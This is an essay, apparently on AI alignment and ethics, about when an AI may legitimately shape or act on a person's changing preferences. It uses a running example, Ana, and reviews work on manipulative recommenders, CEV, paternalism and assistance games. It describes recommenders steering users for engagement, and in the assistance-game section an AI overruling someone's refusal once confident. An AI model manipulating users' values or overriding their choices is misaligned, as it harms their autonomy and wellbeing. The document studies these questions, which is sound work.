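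The results below are for recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users work. A short-sighted recommender optimises only for the next step, while a far-sighted one plans ahead.

| | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
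| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Users then chose items that their earlier selves would, on balance, have disliked. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to where they began and to where random recommendations would have taken them. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company might consider significant.

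The learned model worked well as a substitute for full knowledge. A far-sighted recommender trained on it scored a true total of 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The model overestimated the scores of recommenders without the penalty, but it still ranked the penalised ones higher.

These totals do not show that users were better off. The penalised recommenders scored higher on the sum they were trained to maximise, and they would have done so even if that sum measured the wrong thing. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain from manipulating people, and real users may change in more complicated ways than simulated ones.

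High enough ratings after a move can also outweigh the penalty. Under the same sum, with Town as the natural course for Ana's year, staying scores 72 three times, or 216, and moving scores 101 + 24 + 24 = 149, so she stays. But if a better feed got her to rate later months at 16 instead of 9, moving would score 2 + 176 + 24 + 24 = 226, and the AI would move her. A heavier penalty would prevent that, but only until someone built a more absorbing feed.

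### What would count as doing nothing?

All these methods except scoring by initial preferences depend on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing or taken some other default action. A recommender has to show people something, so it can hardly do nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty choosing a baseline. They most often compare an algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first, but some use another recommender, random posts or no platform at all.

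Random recommendations also influence users' preferences. They caused drift in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, and in the one by Carroll and colleagues they drew users towards the region opposite the one that unpenalised recommenders favoured. A penalty for departing from the course set by random recommendations therefore favours one influence over another.

The problem is worse for an AI that is already part of someone's life. Suppose an AI has filtered Ana's news, run her flat and arranged her evenings for ten years. It could do nothing by switching itself off tonight, but then she would miss her rehearsal. It could carry on as it did yesterday, but that treats its past effects on her as natural. Or its makers could try to work out who she would have become without it, but they would have to reconstruct how those ten years would have gone.

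The definition of inaction can reverse the answer. Suppose the AI moved Ana to the Retreat a year ago, and its makers now decide to score by her preferences under inaction. If inaction means that the AI stops today, and her present tastes last, another year in the Retreat scores 108 and a year in Town scores 36. If it means that the AI never existed, she has her town tastes, and Town scores 72 to the Retreat's 24. The second answer looks like a rescue in the case of the feed, but in the case of the clinic it would mean moving a woman who has stopped drinking back above the bar to satisfy preferences she no longer has.

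Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence where the definition is least clear. This advice is sensible before a system goes into use, but it gives less guidance to an AI that has run someone's life for ten years, since stopping would also be a large intervention.

### Holding people to who they were

An AI can influence people just by continuing to serve their past preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model, M, of its user's values, V, and at every step moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user's values shift a little at random, move towards those of friends and adjust to E, the values that would work best in the present social environment. The assistant adds a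 pull of α(M − V), which draws the user back towards their earlier values because M lags behind V. α represents both how strongly the assistant acts on its model and how persuasive the user finds it.

Suppose E drifts at a steady speed v, and leave out friends and chance. It follows from these equations that the user's values end up a constant distance behind:

E − V = (v / w)(1 + α / λ),

where w is how strongly the user learns from the environment. Without an assistant, the distance is v / w. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.05, it is seven times as great. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, with λ at 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as great. If the assistant never updates, the distance keeps growing.

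Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong alignment to a fixed picture of people's values could lock individuals and groups into values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that more adaptive assistants may be preferable. Users might not notice the problem, because in the model people rely on an assistant more the better it matches their values. In what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, the values of both user and assistant can become outdated while the user keeps relying on the assistant.

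Even if Ana's assistant did nothing, her values would still move towards those of her friends, whose own assistants had been influencing them. So a preference that her own AI had not influenced could still owe a good deal to other people's AIs.

The model assumes that each environment has a best set of values and measures how well people do by how close their values are to that set, so falling behind is bad by definition. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical prescription, and that resisting a change in society may sometimes be a moral necessity. In this model, an assistant would fail Ana if it kept her singing in the choir when everyone around her had taken to the feed, or if it kept her in the bar after all her friends had stopped drinking.

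## The view that a changed preference counts if it changed in the right way

An AI that kept Ana's tastes unchanged could wrong her as much as one that replaced them. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that people's values change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. The makers of an AI therefore have to avoid preventing legitimate changes as well as causing illegitimate ones.

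Ammann thinks a society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian. An AI can have a milder version of this effect without forbidding anything. If a man asks it to suggest a hobby and it picks whatever best fits his current values, he is less likely to come across something he doesn't already value. An AI that scores everything by Ana's starting tastes does the same to her on a larger scale.

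### Three people who came to love jazz

Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it happened. Asking whether the new values are better doesn't help much, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to judge them. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure, so a government can win office legitimately and still pass bad laws.

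In Ammann's examples, Daniel, Elsa and Finley all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender starts showing videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and she thinks Finley's has features of both.

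She attributes the difference to how much each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have quit any evening. Elsa may have chosen to go to the first meetings, but the cult then influenced her in ways that left her little control.

Daniel also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a value that a person only partly grasps so far. He was wasting his evenings by his old tastes and spending them well by his new ones, but Callard thinks he could still be acting rationally because he was following an inkling of that value. Ana could rate the clinic at 2 and still suspect that she is wrong about it, but her table has no place to record that suspicion.

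A commenter objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this objection. She accepts that her criterion will block some good changes, and says it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. But she thinks that abandoning the criterion would risk much worse outcomes.

Another commenter pointed out that powerful people have always shaped values for their own ends, for example by stirring up jingoism. Ammann agreed and added that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside their own history. If brewers and employers shaped what Ana likes about Town, Ammann's criterion casts some doubt on the 6 as well as the 9. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. That seems like a hard test, because small children direct very little of their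 upbringing.

### Tastes that are easier to predict

Ammann argues in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that AI systems can cause illegitimate changes without anyone intending them. She uses Hardt and colleagues' measure of performative power, which is how much a firm's algorithm can change its users. A firm without this power has to predict its users as they are, while a firm with a lot of it can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict and more profitable. The users take no active part in the change, and what the platform chooses to show them makes the change harder for them to correct. An AI assistant might likewise improve its predictions of what a man wants by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries.

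A researcher who co-wrote the work on penalising preference shifts doubted that AI systems would generally make people more predictable. Most recommenders only choose the next item, and clickbait may win a click now while making the user harder to predict later. A system that plans ahead might even steer towards erratic behaviour if that yielded more reward. The researcher added that well-meaning firms would face the problem too, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agreed, but noted that some of the pressure towards predictability comes from the economy around a system. The exchange doesn't undermine her main claim, but it makes her prediction about which way people will change look less secure.

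### Preferences about how preferences change

Ammann applies one criterion to everyone. People could instead have some say in which kinds of influence are acceptable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They don't object to change itself, since surroundings, abilities and behaviour all shape what people like. For example, someone who starts cycling because the bus is late may come to like cycling.

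Whether a change is permissible depends partly on two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, a person with racist instincts may wish not to have them. A preference-change preference is about how a preference forms. Ana might want to like opera but not want to be hypnotised into liking it.

In discussing manipulation, Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they want what they want. On this account, inducing an addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to want methods of preference change that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them reach their own goals. They leave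 the exact boundaries to later research.

Preferences about how one's preferences change can also change, just as meta-preferences can, so somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the answer Ana gives before a month of using the feed or the one she gives after it. Even the earlier answer may be a poor guide to methods of influence she has never encountered.

### A conversation that works like brainwashing

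Most people object to brainwashing, but hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) points out that an AI might be able to brainwash someone through such a conversation. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but people have fallen in love in less time, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an AI.

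Suppose an AI asks Ana in advance which methods it may use to change her preferences. She rules out drugs and hypnosis but allows conversation. It talks to her, and ten minutes later she wants to spend her life in front of the feed. The AI has kept to her stated preferences about change. Armstrong warns that such preferences won't be enough, because it is hard to tell how much people's approval of conversation depends on the effects it has had on them so far.

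Ana's case is also a problem for Ammann's criterion. She could have left at any point, but the conversation kept her from wanting to. A defender could reply that this is not a real ability to correct the change, and examine what her new view depended on. A good teacher can convince most pupils of Pythagoras's theorem but would struggle to convince them that it is false. If the AI could just as easily have talked Ana into the opposite view, her own judgement had little influence on the view she came to hold.

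This view works better for beliefs than for tastes. Ana's parents could perhaps have raised her to love boxing instead of singing, and few people would call her love of singing illegitimate for that reason. Conversation still differs from brainwashing, but to tell them apart we need to know how much power the AI has over Ana as well as what method it uses.

### Conditions on the path

Kanwal and Tran would put limits on where an AI may take someone, whatever method it uses. Their model comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system. At each step t there is a state of the world x_t, the person's preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t, the AI's action a_t, and the design of the interaction m_t, such as how a screen presents the options. The next step follows with some probability from all five:

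(x_t+1, θ_t+1, b_t+1) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Separating a_t from m_t helps show whether the algorithm or its designers caused a change. The four layers of preferences are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The AI considers only policies that meet five conditions and looks for the one with the highest estimated well-being for the person over the whole path, τ. Kanwal and Tran call the conditions meta-preferences, although designers choose them and the person might not share them.

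| Condition | Requirement | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh | How differently the layers would have her act |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Whether, at the end, she would rather have taken another path |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ_t ≤ B, and every Δ_t ≤ δ_max | How far her choices differ from those she would make under a baseline policy |
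| Epistemic integrity | E[error(b_t+1)] ≤ error(b_t) | How accurate her forecasts are |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula | How far her actions determine what happens next |

For inner coherence, D_coh is the disagreement between layers given s_t, which covers the world and the person's beliefs. γ can make distant conflict count for less. One measure of disagreement that Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. Suppose the Ana who drinks would go to the bar on 90% of evenings if she followed her cravings, and on 10% if she followed her values. The divergence is then 0.53. If the clinic cuts the figure for her cravings to 20%, the divergence falls to 0.01.

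The same measure can favour the feed. If the feed changes the other Ana's cravings but not her belief that evenings are for singing, the disagreement rises. If it changes that belief about how to live too, the disagreement disappears. She goes through some conflict along the way, but a more thorough conversion scores better in the end.

Reflective endorsement uses θ_T, her preferences at the end, so after a year both the clinic and the feed pass. Scoring everything by final preferences has the same weakness. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window instead, but a window that included the first month would rule out both moves.

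Under bounded influence, Δ_t is the distance between her average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. If her preference is the Retreat's rating minus Town's, it goes from −4 to 6, a distance of 10 that lasts for 11 months and adds up to 110. The sum is the same for the clinic and the feed, so no budget B can allow one and forbid the other. The formula also assigns zero influence to an AI that is equally likely to push her 10 points in either direction, because the average doesn't change. δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, however slowly she gets there.

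Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest condition to check, because it concerns facts. Suppose Ana thinks she has a 30% chance of being able to stop watching after a week, the AI reassures her until she says 90%, and then she can't stop. The squared error of her forecast has risen from 0.09 to 0.81, so the AI fails the condition. Correcting false beliefs can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories shaped students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changed those preferences. But a feed that never misleads Ana would pass this condition.

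Empowerment best distinguishes the two stories. If Ana can reliably choose among four ways to spend an evening, her choice carries two bits of information about what happens, but it carries none if she always ends up watching the feed. Kanwal and Tran want an AI to protect this kind of control more strongly when it is unsure what a person wants, and to include the person's ability to keep developing their beliefs and preferences. They give no formula for that ability, and counting the ways Ana can spend an evening would not measure it.

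Testing whether an AI's influence is bounded would require an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign many people to an AI or a baseline and compare how the two groups choose among the same options. This would show the average effect, but not the effect on Ana. The way researchers describe the options can also change the result, since people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

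Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and leave open the tolerances, the baseline and how to represent the layers. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's existing course includes addiction or violence. This concession would let Ana go to the clinic, but only after someone had decided, outside the formulas, that her drinking was an addiction.

### What a better-informed Ana would want

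A rival approach is to ignore how Ana's preferences changed and work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it properly. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for an AI, not its permanent rule. An AI serving only Ana would not need to reconcile different people, although different versions of her might still disagree.

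Carroll and colleagues treat this as a case of privileged reward, in which designers choose one set of preferences, θ*, and the AI scores every step by it. They see nothing wrong with this if θ* leads to good behaviour, but choosing θ* takes a moral judgement from outside the model. The AI may also move the person's preferences away from θ* while acting on it, as it did with Derek the poet. θ* may even be a set of preferences that nobody could come to have. An ideal Ana with endless patience might give a month of string quartets a 10, while the actual Ana would be bored. A defender can fix this last problem by asking what the ideal Ana would want for the actual one.

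This approach handles Armstrong's conversation better. If the ideal Ana knows what those ten minutes would do, she can object to them, however pleasant. But the AI has to work out what she would say.

### Where the reflection happens

The AI may control the setting in which Ana reflects. It can choose her books and company while she spends a year thinking about how to live, or choose the simulated equivalents if it simulates her thinking instead. A simple version of the approach would predict how she would rate each option after trying it, but she might well rate heroin highly. The AI needs to know what she would think with the benefit of experience but without the damage that experience can do, so its makers must already know which changes count as damage. This brings back the question of which changes are legitimate, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

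One reply is that the makers can set the conditions of reflection before the AI acts, so the AI would gain nothing by surrounding Ana with people who love the feed. This removes the incentive to rig the conditions, but it doesn't show that the makers chose the right ones.

Yudkowsky's answer to that is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, so Ana would choose the conditions for her own extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual conditions, such as full information and plenty of time, are meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in emotional moments, and emotional decisions can be more consistent. So the ideal Ana depends on what the actual Ana thinks good reflection is, an opinion she formed in Town or in the Retreat.

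Another reply is that the AI could simulate Ana reflecting in Town, at the clinic and at her sister's, and act only if she reaches the same answer in all three. Ammann doubts that a person always has a single idealised self, and if Ana has several, the AI would have to do nothing. But if she did reach the same answer in such different surroundings, it would be hard to dismiss that answer as a product of any one of them.

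Critics also doubt that an AI could carry out the full proposal. To predict how humanity would grow up together, it would have to forecast years of cultural change, including the effects of its own later discoveries, and small errors could compound until the forecast was useless. Predicting what one woman would think of one clinic is a much smaller task.

### The clinic and the feed

Ana's ratings are the same in both stories, so either approach needs other facts to decide between them.

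| | Facts about how she changed | Facts about what she would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Did she suspect it might help? Could she leave in the second week? Did the staff explain the treatment? | Does she want the drink itself, or the company in the bar? Sober and informed, would she still refuse? |
| The feed | Did she know what a month would do to her? Could she switch it off in the second week? Who tuned it, and for what purpose? | If she saw her later evenings in advance, would she want them? Would her 9 survive a month away? |

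People can check much of the first column without a theory of Ana's true self. For example, an inspector can check whether the clinic's door is locked. There is no direct way to find out what an ideal Ana would prefer, although sending the actual Ana to her sister's for a month would provide some evidence.

The two approaches can disagree. If the AI drags Ana to the clinic and locks her in, the change is illegitimate by Ammann's criterion, even if a sober and well-informed Ana would have asked for it. The feed can produce the opposite disagreement. Suppose Ana suspects the feed has some value, tries it on Sundays with a working off switch, takes breaks, and still prefers it a year later. She has directed the change much as Daniel did, but an ideal Ana might consider how she now spends her evenings and want to return to the choir.

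An AI could move Ana only when the move is acceptable under both approaches. That rule would keep her away from the feed in most versions of the story, but in the version where she drinks, it would leave her above the bar whenever she refused to go. On a sober morning, she might ask the clinic to lock the door for the first week, whatever she says later. She would then have directed the change without being able to stop it. Its legitimacy would depend on how much authority her morning request has over her that night.

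## The view that the person should choose the environment

The views so far are attempts to find a rule for when a move would be good for Ana. Someone who objects to paternalism can reject them all, even if the AI is certain that she would be glad to go and glad to stay. On this view, preferring a place is not the same as consenting to be moved there, and where she lives is her decision to make. If she asks the clinic on a sober morning to lock the door, she is at least making that decision herself.

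One practical reason to leave such decisions to Ana is that she usually knows more about her own life than anyone else does. That reason weakens as the AI gets to know her, so an opponent of paternalism who relies only on it has little argument against an AI that is nearly always right. A stronger claim is that deciding how to live is part of having a life of one's own, and that even a perfect forecast of Ana's decision cannot replace her making it.

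### Ignorance and informed choice

Almost everyone accepts some interference with people who don't know what they are doing. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes two friends talking on a subway platform. One means to go uptown but, distracted by the conversation, says goodbye and jumps onto a downtown train. His friend steps in after him and drags him off. He is upset until he learns that he had boarded the wrong train.

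London and Heidari think the friend's act was justified because it met four conditions. The table compares the friend's act with that of an AI that takes the Ana who drinks to the clinic against her will.

| Condition | The friend on the platform | The AI and the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The helper knows what the person would choose if well informed and thinking clearly | He wanted to go uptown | Only if Ana's mornings show what she values |
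| The person is missing a fact that would change their choice | He doesn't know which train it is | She knows what drinking does to her, but not what a month at the clinic is like |
| The helper can't tell them in time | The train is about to leave | The AI can tell her tomorrow |
| The interference is no worse for the person than the risk it averts | A tug on the arm against a trip the wrong way | A month away from home against losing her job |

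If any of the four conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. An AI will usually fail to meet the third. The friend had only a few seconds, while an AI that runs Ana's flat can talk to her over several days. It could reasonably stop her from stepping in front of a bus without discussing it first, but it would have time to discuss where she will live for a year.

Someone who wants to move Ana could answer that talking to her is not enough. If the Retreat is what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, nobody can tell Ana what a month there is like, so the AI can't give her a fact that might change her mind. But this argument would let the AI move her to almost any place she had never tried. It also fits poorly with the first condition, which concerns what Ana would choose by her own values. The clinic might serve values she already has, since she wants to sleep and keep her job,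 but she would come to prefer the feed only if it gave her new values. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work, so their conditions don't cover a move whose whole purpose is to change her values.

London and Heidari also separate considered values from passing preferences. They think a person who makes a momentous choice on a whim has suffered a breakdown in agency, though choosing between a wooden and a mechanical pencil that way does no harm. The Ana who drinks may have considered values in the morning and passing preferences in the evening, but her behaviour alone can't establish this, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies. London and Heidari expect helpers to misjudge other people's values often, so they want AI systems to avoid paternalism wherever possible. In one of their examples, someone worried about an older person's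 safety buys a system that monitors the older person and reports back, when the older person cares more about privacy.

### What a move takes away

London and Heidari build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which concerns what people are actually able to do and be. What Ana can do depends on her resources, her characteristics (such as her health and skills), and the society around her. An AI that controls her environment can alter all three.

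They set two minimum conditions for any interaction. It must leave the person at least one way of living that meets a basic standard of health, bodily integrity, company, control over their surroundings and similar things. It must also not take away the lives they consider best without leaving something as good. Write Q for the lives open to Ana before the interaction, Q′ for those open to her afterwards, and v(b) for how well a life b does on each of her goals, scored separately. M(Q, v) is the set of lives in Q that no other life in Q beats, where beating a life means doing at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The condition is that

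for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b),

where ⪰ means at least as good on every goal.

This explains what is wrong with the feed better than Ana's ratings do, and it judges both the feed and the clinic without using her 9s. Even if nobody stops her leaving the feed, after a month she can't sit through a rehearsal, so she can no longer live as a singer. By the values she had before the move, nothing the feed offers makes up for that. The clinic, if she can leave it, still lets her go back to Town, and it also lets her do things that drinking had prevented.

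The condition is very strict, though, because a gain on one goal never makes up for a loss on another. Suppose Ana cares about singing and sunshine, and the AI could move her to a sunny village with no choir. If she couldn't come back, the move would fail the condition even if singing mattered to her only a little. London and Heidari would leave the choice between such lives to her. An AI can satisfy the condition much more easily if it leaves her a way back that she remains able to use.

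### Opportunity instead of preference

The economist Robert Sugden would answer the question without relying on people's preferences. Behavioural economists have found that people's choices are often inconsistent, and many of them, including Thaler and Sunstein, concluded that governments could help people act on their true preferences. Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, objects that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices. He sees no good evidence for the inner agent. If it doesn't exist, nobody can recover its preferences by correcting people's mistakes. Steiner has similar doubts about true preferences but still wants AI systems to model what people want, while Sugden looks for a standard that doesn't require knowing this.

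His standard is that more opportunity is better for each person than less, as that person sees it, including opportunities to change their mind. By this standard, both Town and the Retreat should stay open to Ana every month. Nobody has to compare her 9 with her 6 or decide which version of Ana should count, and whether she keeps going back and forth is up to her.

Sugden also points out that economists often write as if they were advising a benevolent planner. Such a planner, on learning that Ana would be better off elsewhere, could move her without her agreement. Sugden thinks that anyone who wants to stop a person from making a bad choice should talk to that person, not to a self-appointed guardian. An AI that learns Ana's preferences so that it can choose for her looks a lot like such a guardian.

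One objection is that the Ana who sings has no reason to want more opportunities for a later Ana whose tastes would horrify her. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, answers that people can regard their future preferences as their own without knowing what they will be, or even liking them. Someone who leaves a decision for later is delegating it to their future self. This is persuasive if Ana will think the decision over when the time comes, or will spend the years in between becoming the person she wants to be. It is much less so if the AI can decide what the later Ana will be like, because then she is delegating the decision to the AI.

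In the same paper, Sugden replies to a critic, Christian Schubert, who would judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. An AI could use that idea to justify sending Ana somewhere unfamiliar. Sugden asks the reader to choose between a well-stocked supermarket and a shop that sells only a few esoteric products the reader has never tried. Most people doing their weekly shopping would want the supermarket, and he thinks learning new tastes is a secondary concern.

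Sugden is writing about markets, where many sellers compete and no single seller controls a buyer's surroundings. By his standard, the feed is one more opportunity, even when it comes in half-hour portions that lead Ana to give up singing, and the Ana who drinks gets no special help. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity takes priority over welfare and its parts, such as health.

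### Leaving room to shape a life

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) considers the same question for an AI far more capable than the people it helps. It begins with judges, who follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Yudkowsky came to see the law as a predictable environment in which people can improve their own futures. He thinks a powerful AI might help people in a similar way.

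He argues that very strong help can go wrong because what happens to people may stop depending on what they do. People who expect someone to rescue them may also stop trying, as some heirs with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do.

Suppose an AI wants a person to have at least $1,000,000, forecasts that they will earn $999,750, and gives them $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, the person would have ended up with at least a million whatever they did, even though they seem to have earned nearly all of it. The table compares this AI with one that gives the person a million and leaves the rest to them.

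| | The person works as forecast | The person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes up any shortfall | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The AI gives a flat million | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The larger gift leaves the person more control, since every dollar they earn makes them a dollar richer than they would otherwise have been. Yudkowsky admits it is odd to care how an AI decided to hand over $250. He answers that people care how some things come about but not others. It doesn't matter who cures cancer as long as somebody does, but a person may want to control their own life and not just believe they do.

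One reader of *Free to Optimize* proposed looking instead at what the AI would have done if the person had acted differently. Another suggested checking whether the outcomes would differ about as much as the actions. A third thought the person with the $250 still has a good deal of control, because they decide whether to get rich by working or live idly on the AI's money. That seems right if they care about how they spend their days as well as the total they end up with.

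An AI that kept adjusting Ana's surroundings until her rating reached 9 would act much like the AI that makes up any shortfall. Yudkowsky suggests a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes, as they use gravity. For Ana, this might mean a bus to the Retreat every Monday and another back every Friday, at a fixed fare, with an honest leaflet about what a month there does to people. A reader made a similar point about unemployment benefits, preferring a fixed sum under fixed rules to an official who decides case by case what would improve the recipient.

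Another reader worried that very good rules might be too complicated for people to follow. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about modern law, and a reply pointed out that people need to understand only the rules, not the reasoning that produced them. A harder problem is that an AI that can predict what Ana will do under any set of rules can choose how her life goes by choosing the rules. For example, she might take a bus that left on Monday but not one that left on Tuesday. Anyone can check that the timetable is fair and simple, but it doesn't show whether the AI picked Monday because it wanted her to go.

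### When overruling someone seems right

Suppose Ana drinks so much one night that she collapses, and the AI calls an ambulance although she has told it never to do that. Few people would object, because she can't decide, there is no time to wait, and there is little doubt about what she would want. Once she wakes up, though, the AI can ask her about the next step, so the emergency doesn't justify a month at the clinic. When someone can't make decisions for a long time, it is widely accepted that a proxy should try to make the choice that person would have made, based on the person's own goals and values. London and Heidari take this as support for their view, though critics of the practice say that proxies often don't know what the person would have wanted.

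In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly would allow much more coercion. She argues that people's decisions often defeat their own goals, so in many cases a government would help them by preventing them from acting on those decisions. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her view that people are "intractably irrational" and that care and introspection will not fix this. If Conly is right, telling Ana once more about her liver would be pointless, and the requirement to inform her first would only let her keep drinking.

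This is a serious argument for the clinic. Ana wants to keep her job, she has heard all the facts, and she goes to the bar anyway. Conly does not propose to tell people what their goals should be, so her argument would not justify moving a singer to the feed. But it depends on knowing Ana's goals and on those goals not changing. If a month of the feed makes watching her goal, coercion that serves her goals would start to mean keeping her friends in the choir from interrupting her viewing. An AI that controls Ana's environment might be able to change her goals in this way, which a government that bans a product usually can't do.

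People who bind themselves in advance are an easier case because they choose the restriction. London and Heidari mention software that stops a person from sending messages when drunk, and an AI that an older person could install to cut off calls from scammers. They think such systems are permissible because the person sets them up to prevent a specific problem they foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in duration and scope. A door that Ana asks the clinic to lock for a week seems to qualify. If she asks the AI to lock her in for good after a month of the feed, she has made the request herself, but the restriction has no time limit.

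Sugden finds this kind of case awkward. In his formal work, an opportunity to restrict one's own future opportunities has no value, and a responsible person, as he ideally conceives of one, does not want to do it. Markets can't be relied on to provide such restrictions either. If one business sells Ana a lock in the morning, its competitors will be ready to sell her the key at night, so the lock may not work unless selling keys is banned. Sugden concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against a passing urge to consume something addictive, and that his standard may need to change as a result. He considers these cases exceptional and thinks critics give them too much attention. He is probably right about most purchases, but the cases in which people disagree most about moving Ana are all of this kind.

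### Asking before acting

The simplest way to respect Ana's choice is to ask her which environment she wants. Researchers including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell have modelled why an AI might ask, using what they call an assistance game. In this game, a person and an AI share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI tries to maximise that function, so it has a reason to learn about it from what the person does and says.

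Suppose the AI doesn't know whether Ana, with her town tastes, would rate a month in the Retreat at 7 or at 2. Over a year, moving her would gain 84 − 72 = 12 points if she would rate it 7 and lose 72 − 24 = 48 points if she would rate it 2. The AI is 90% sure that the rating is 7, while Ana knows which rating is correct.

| What the AI does | If she rates it 7 | If she rates it 2 | Expected gain |
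|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her in Town | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves her without asking | 12 | −48 | 6 |
| Asks, and does as she says | 12 | 0 | 10.8 |

Asking does best because it lets Ana prevent the mistake. But the AI defers to her only because she knows something it doesn't, and it stops when what she knows is no longer worth the trouble of asking. If the question annoys her by one point, the AI will move her without asking once it is about 98% sure. It will also do so if it thinks she gives the wrong answer more than about 31% of the time, because moving her straight away then has the higher expected gain. So an AI that follows the model perfectly will overrule the Ana who drinks if it thinks she is mistaken about her own interests.

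The model also works only if the person has a fixed reward function, and Ana does not. An AI that scores each month by her tastes in that month can already calculate that a year in the Retreat comes to 101 and a year in Town to 72, so it learns nothing by asking her and will treat her refusal as an error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what it means to match someone's preferences once they change or conflict. Ana may not have a view about the Retreat until somebody asks, in which case the conversation helps her form one.

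Someone who thinks Ana has a right to decide would have to add a separate rule that the AI needs her agreement even when it is certain what she will say. The rule would have to specify what counts as agreement, because the AI could get the answer it prefers by choosing whether to ask Ana when she is drinking at breakfast or at midnight. London and Heidari count it as deception to hide an option from someone or misrepresent how feasible it is, so an AI that falsely told Ana the choir was full would not have her consent to anything that followed. They count it as coercion to threaten to make someone worse off without the right to do so. A sensible rule would probably also require the AI to tell Ana how the Retreat would change her tastes. If nobody can really explain that change to her, her consent is not informed, but she can still agree to take a risk, as people do when they marry or emigrate.

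### Keeping her options open

An AI could also avoid the question of what Ana wants and try to keep as many things as possible within her reach. The usual measure of this is empowerment. It treats her actions as signals sent through a channel to the future, and asks how much those actions could determine what happens. Its formal definition is the channel capacity

max I(A; S′),

where A is her action, S′ is the state of the world some time later, I is how many bits of information the action carries about that state, and the maximum is over every way she might distribute her choices among the available actions.

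If Ana can choose between Town and the Retreat and always gets the one she chooses, her empowerment is log2(2) = 1 bit. If she is in the Retreat and can't leave, it is log2(1) = 0 bits. If the AI sends her to the wrong place one time in ten, whichever she picks, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If it sends her to the wrong place half the time, her choice has no effect on where she ends up, so her empowerment is 0.

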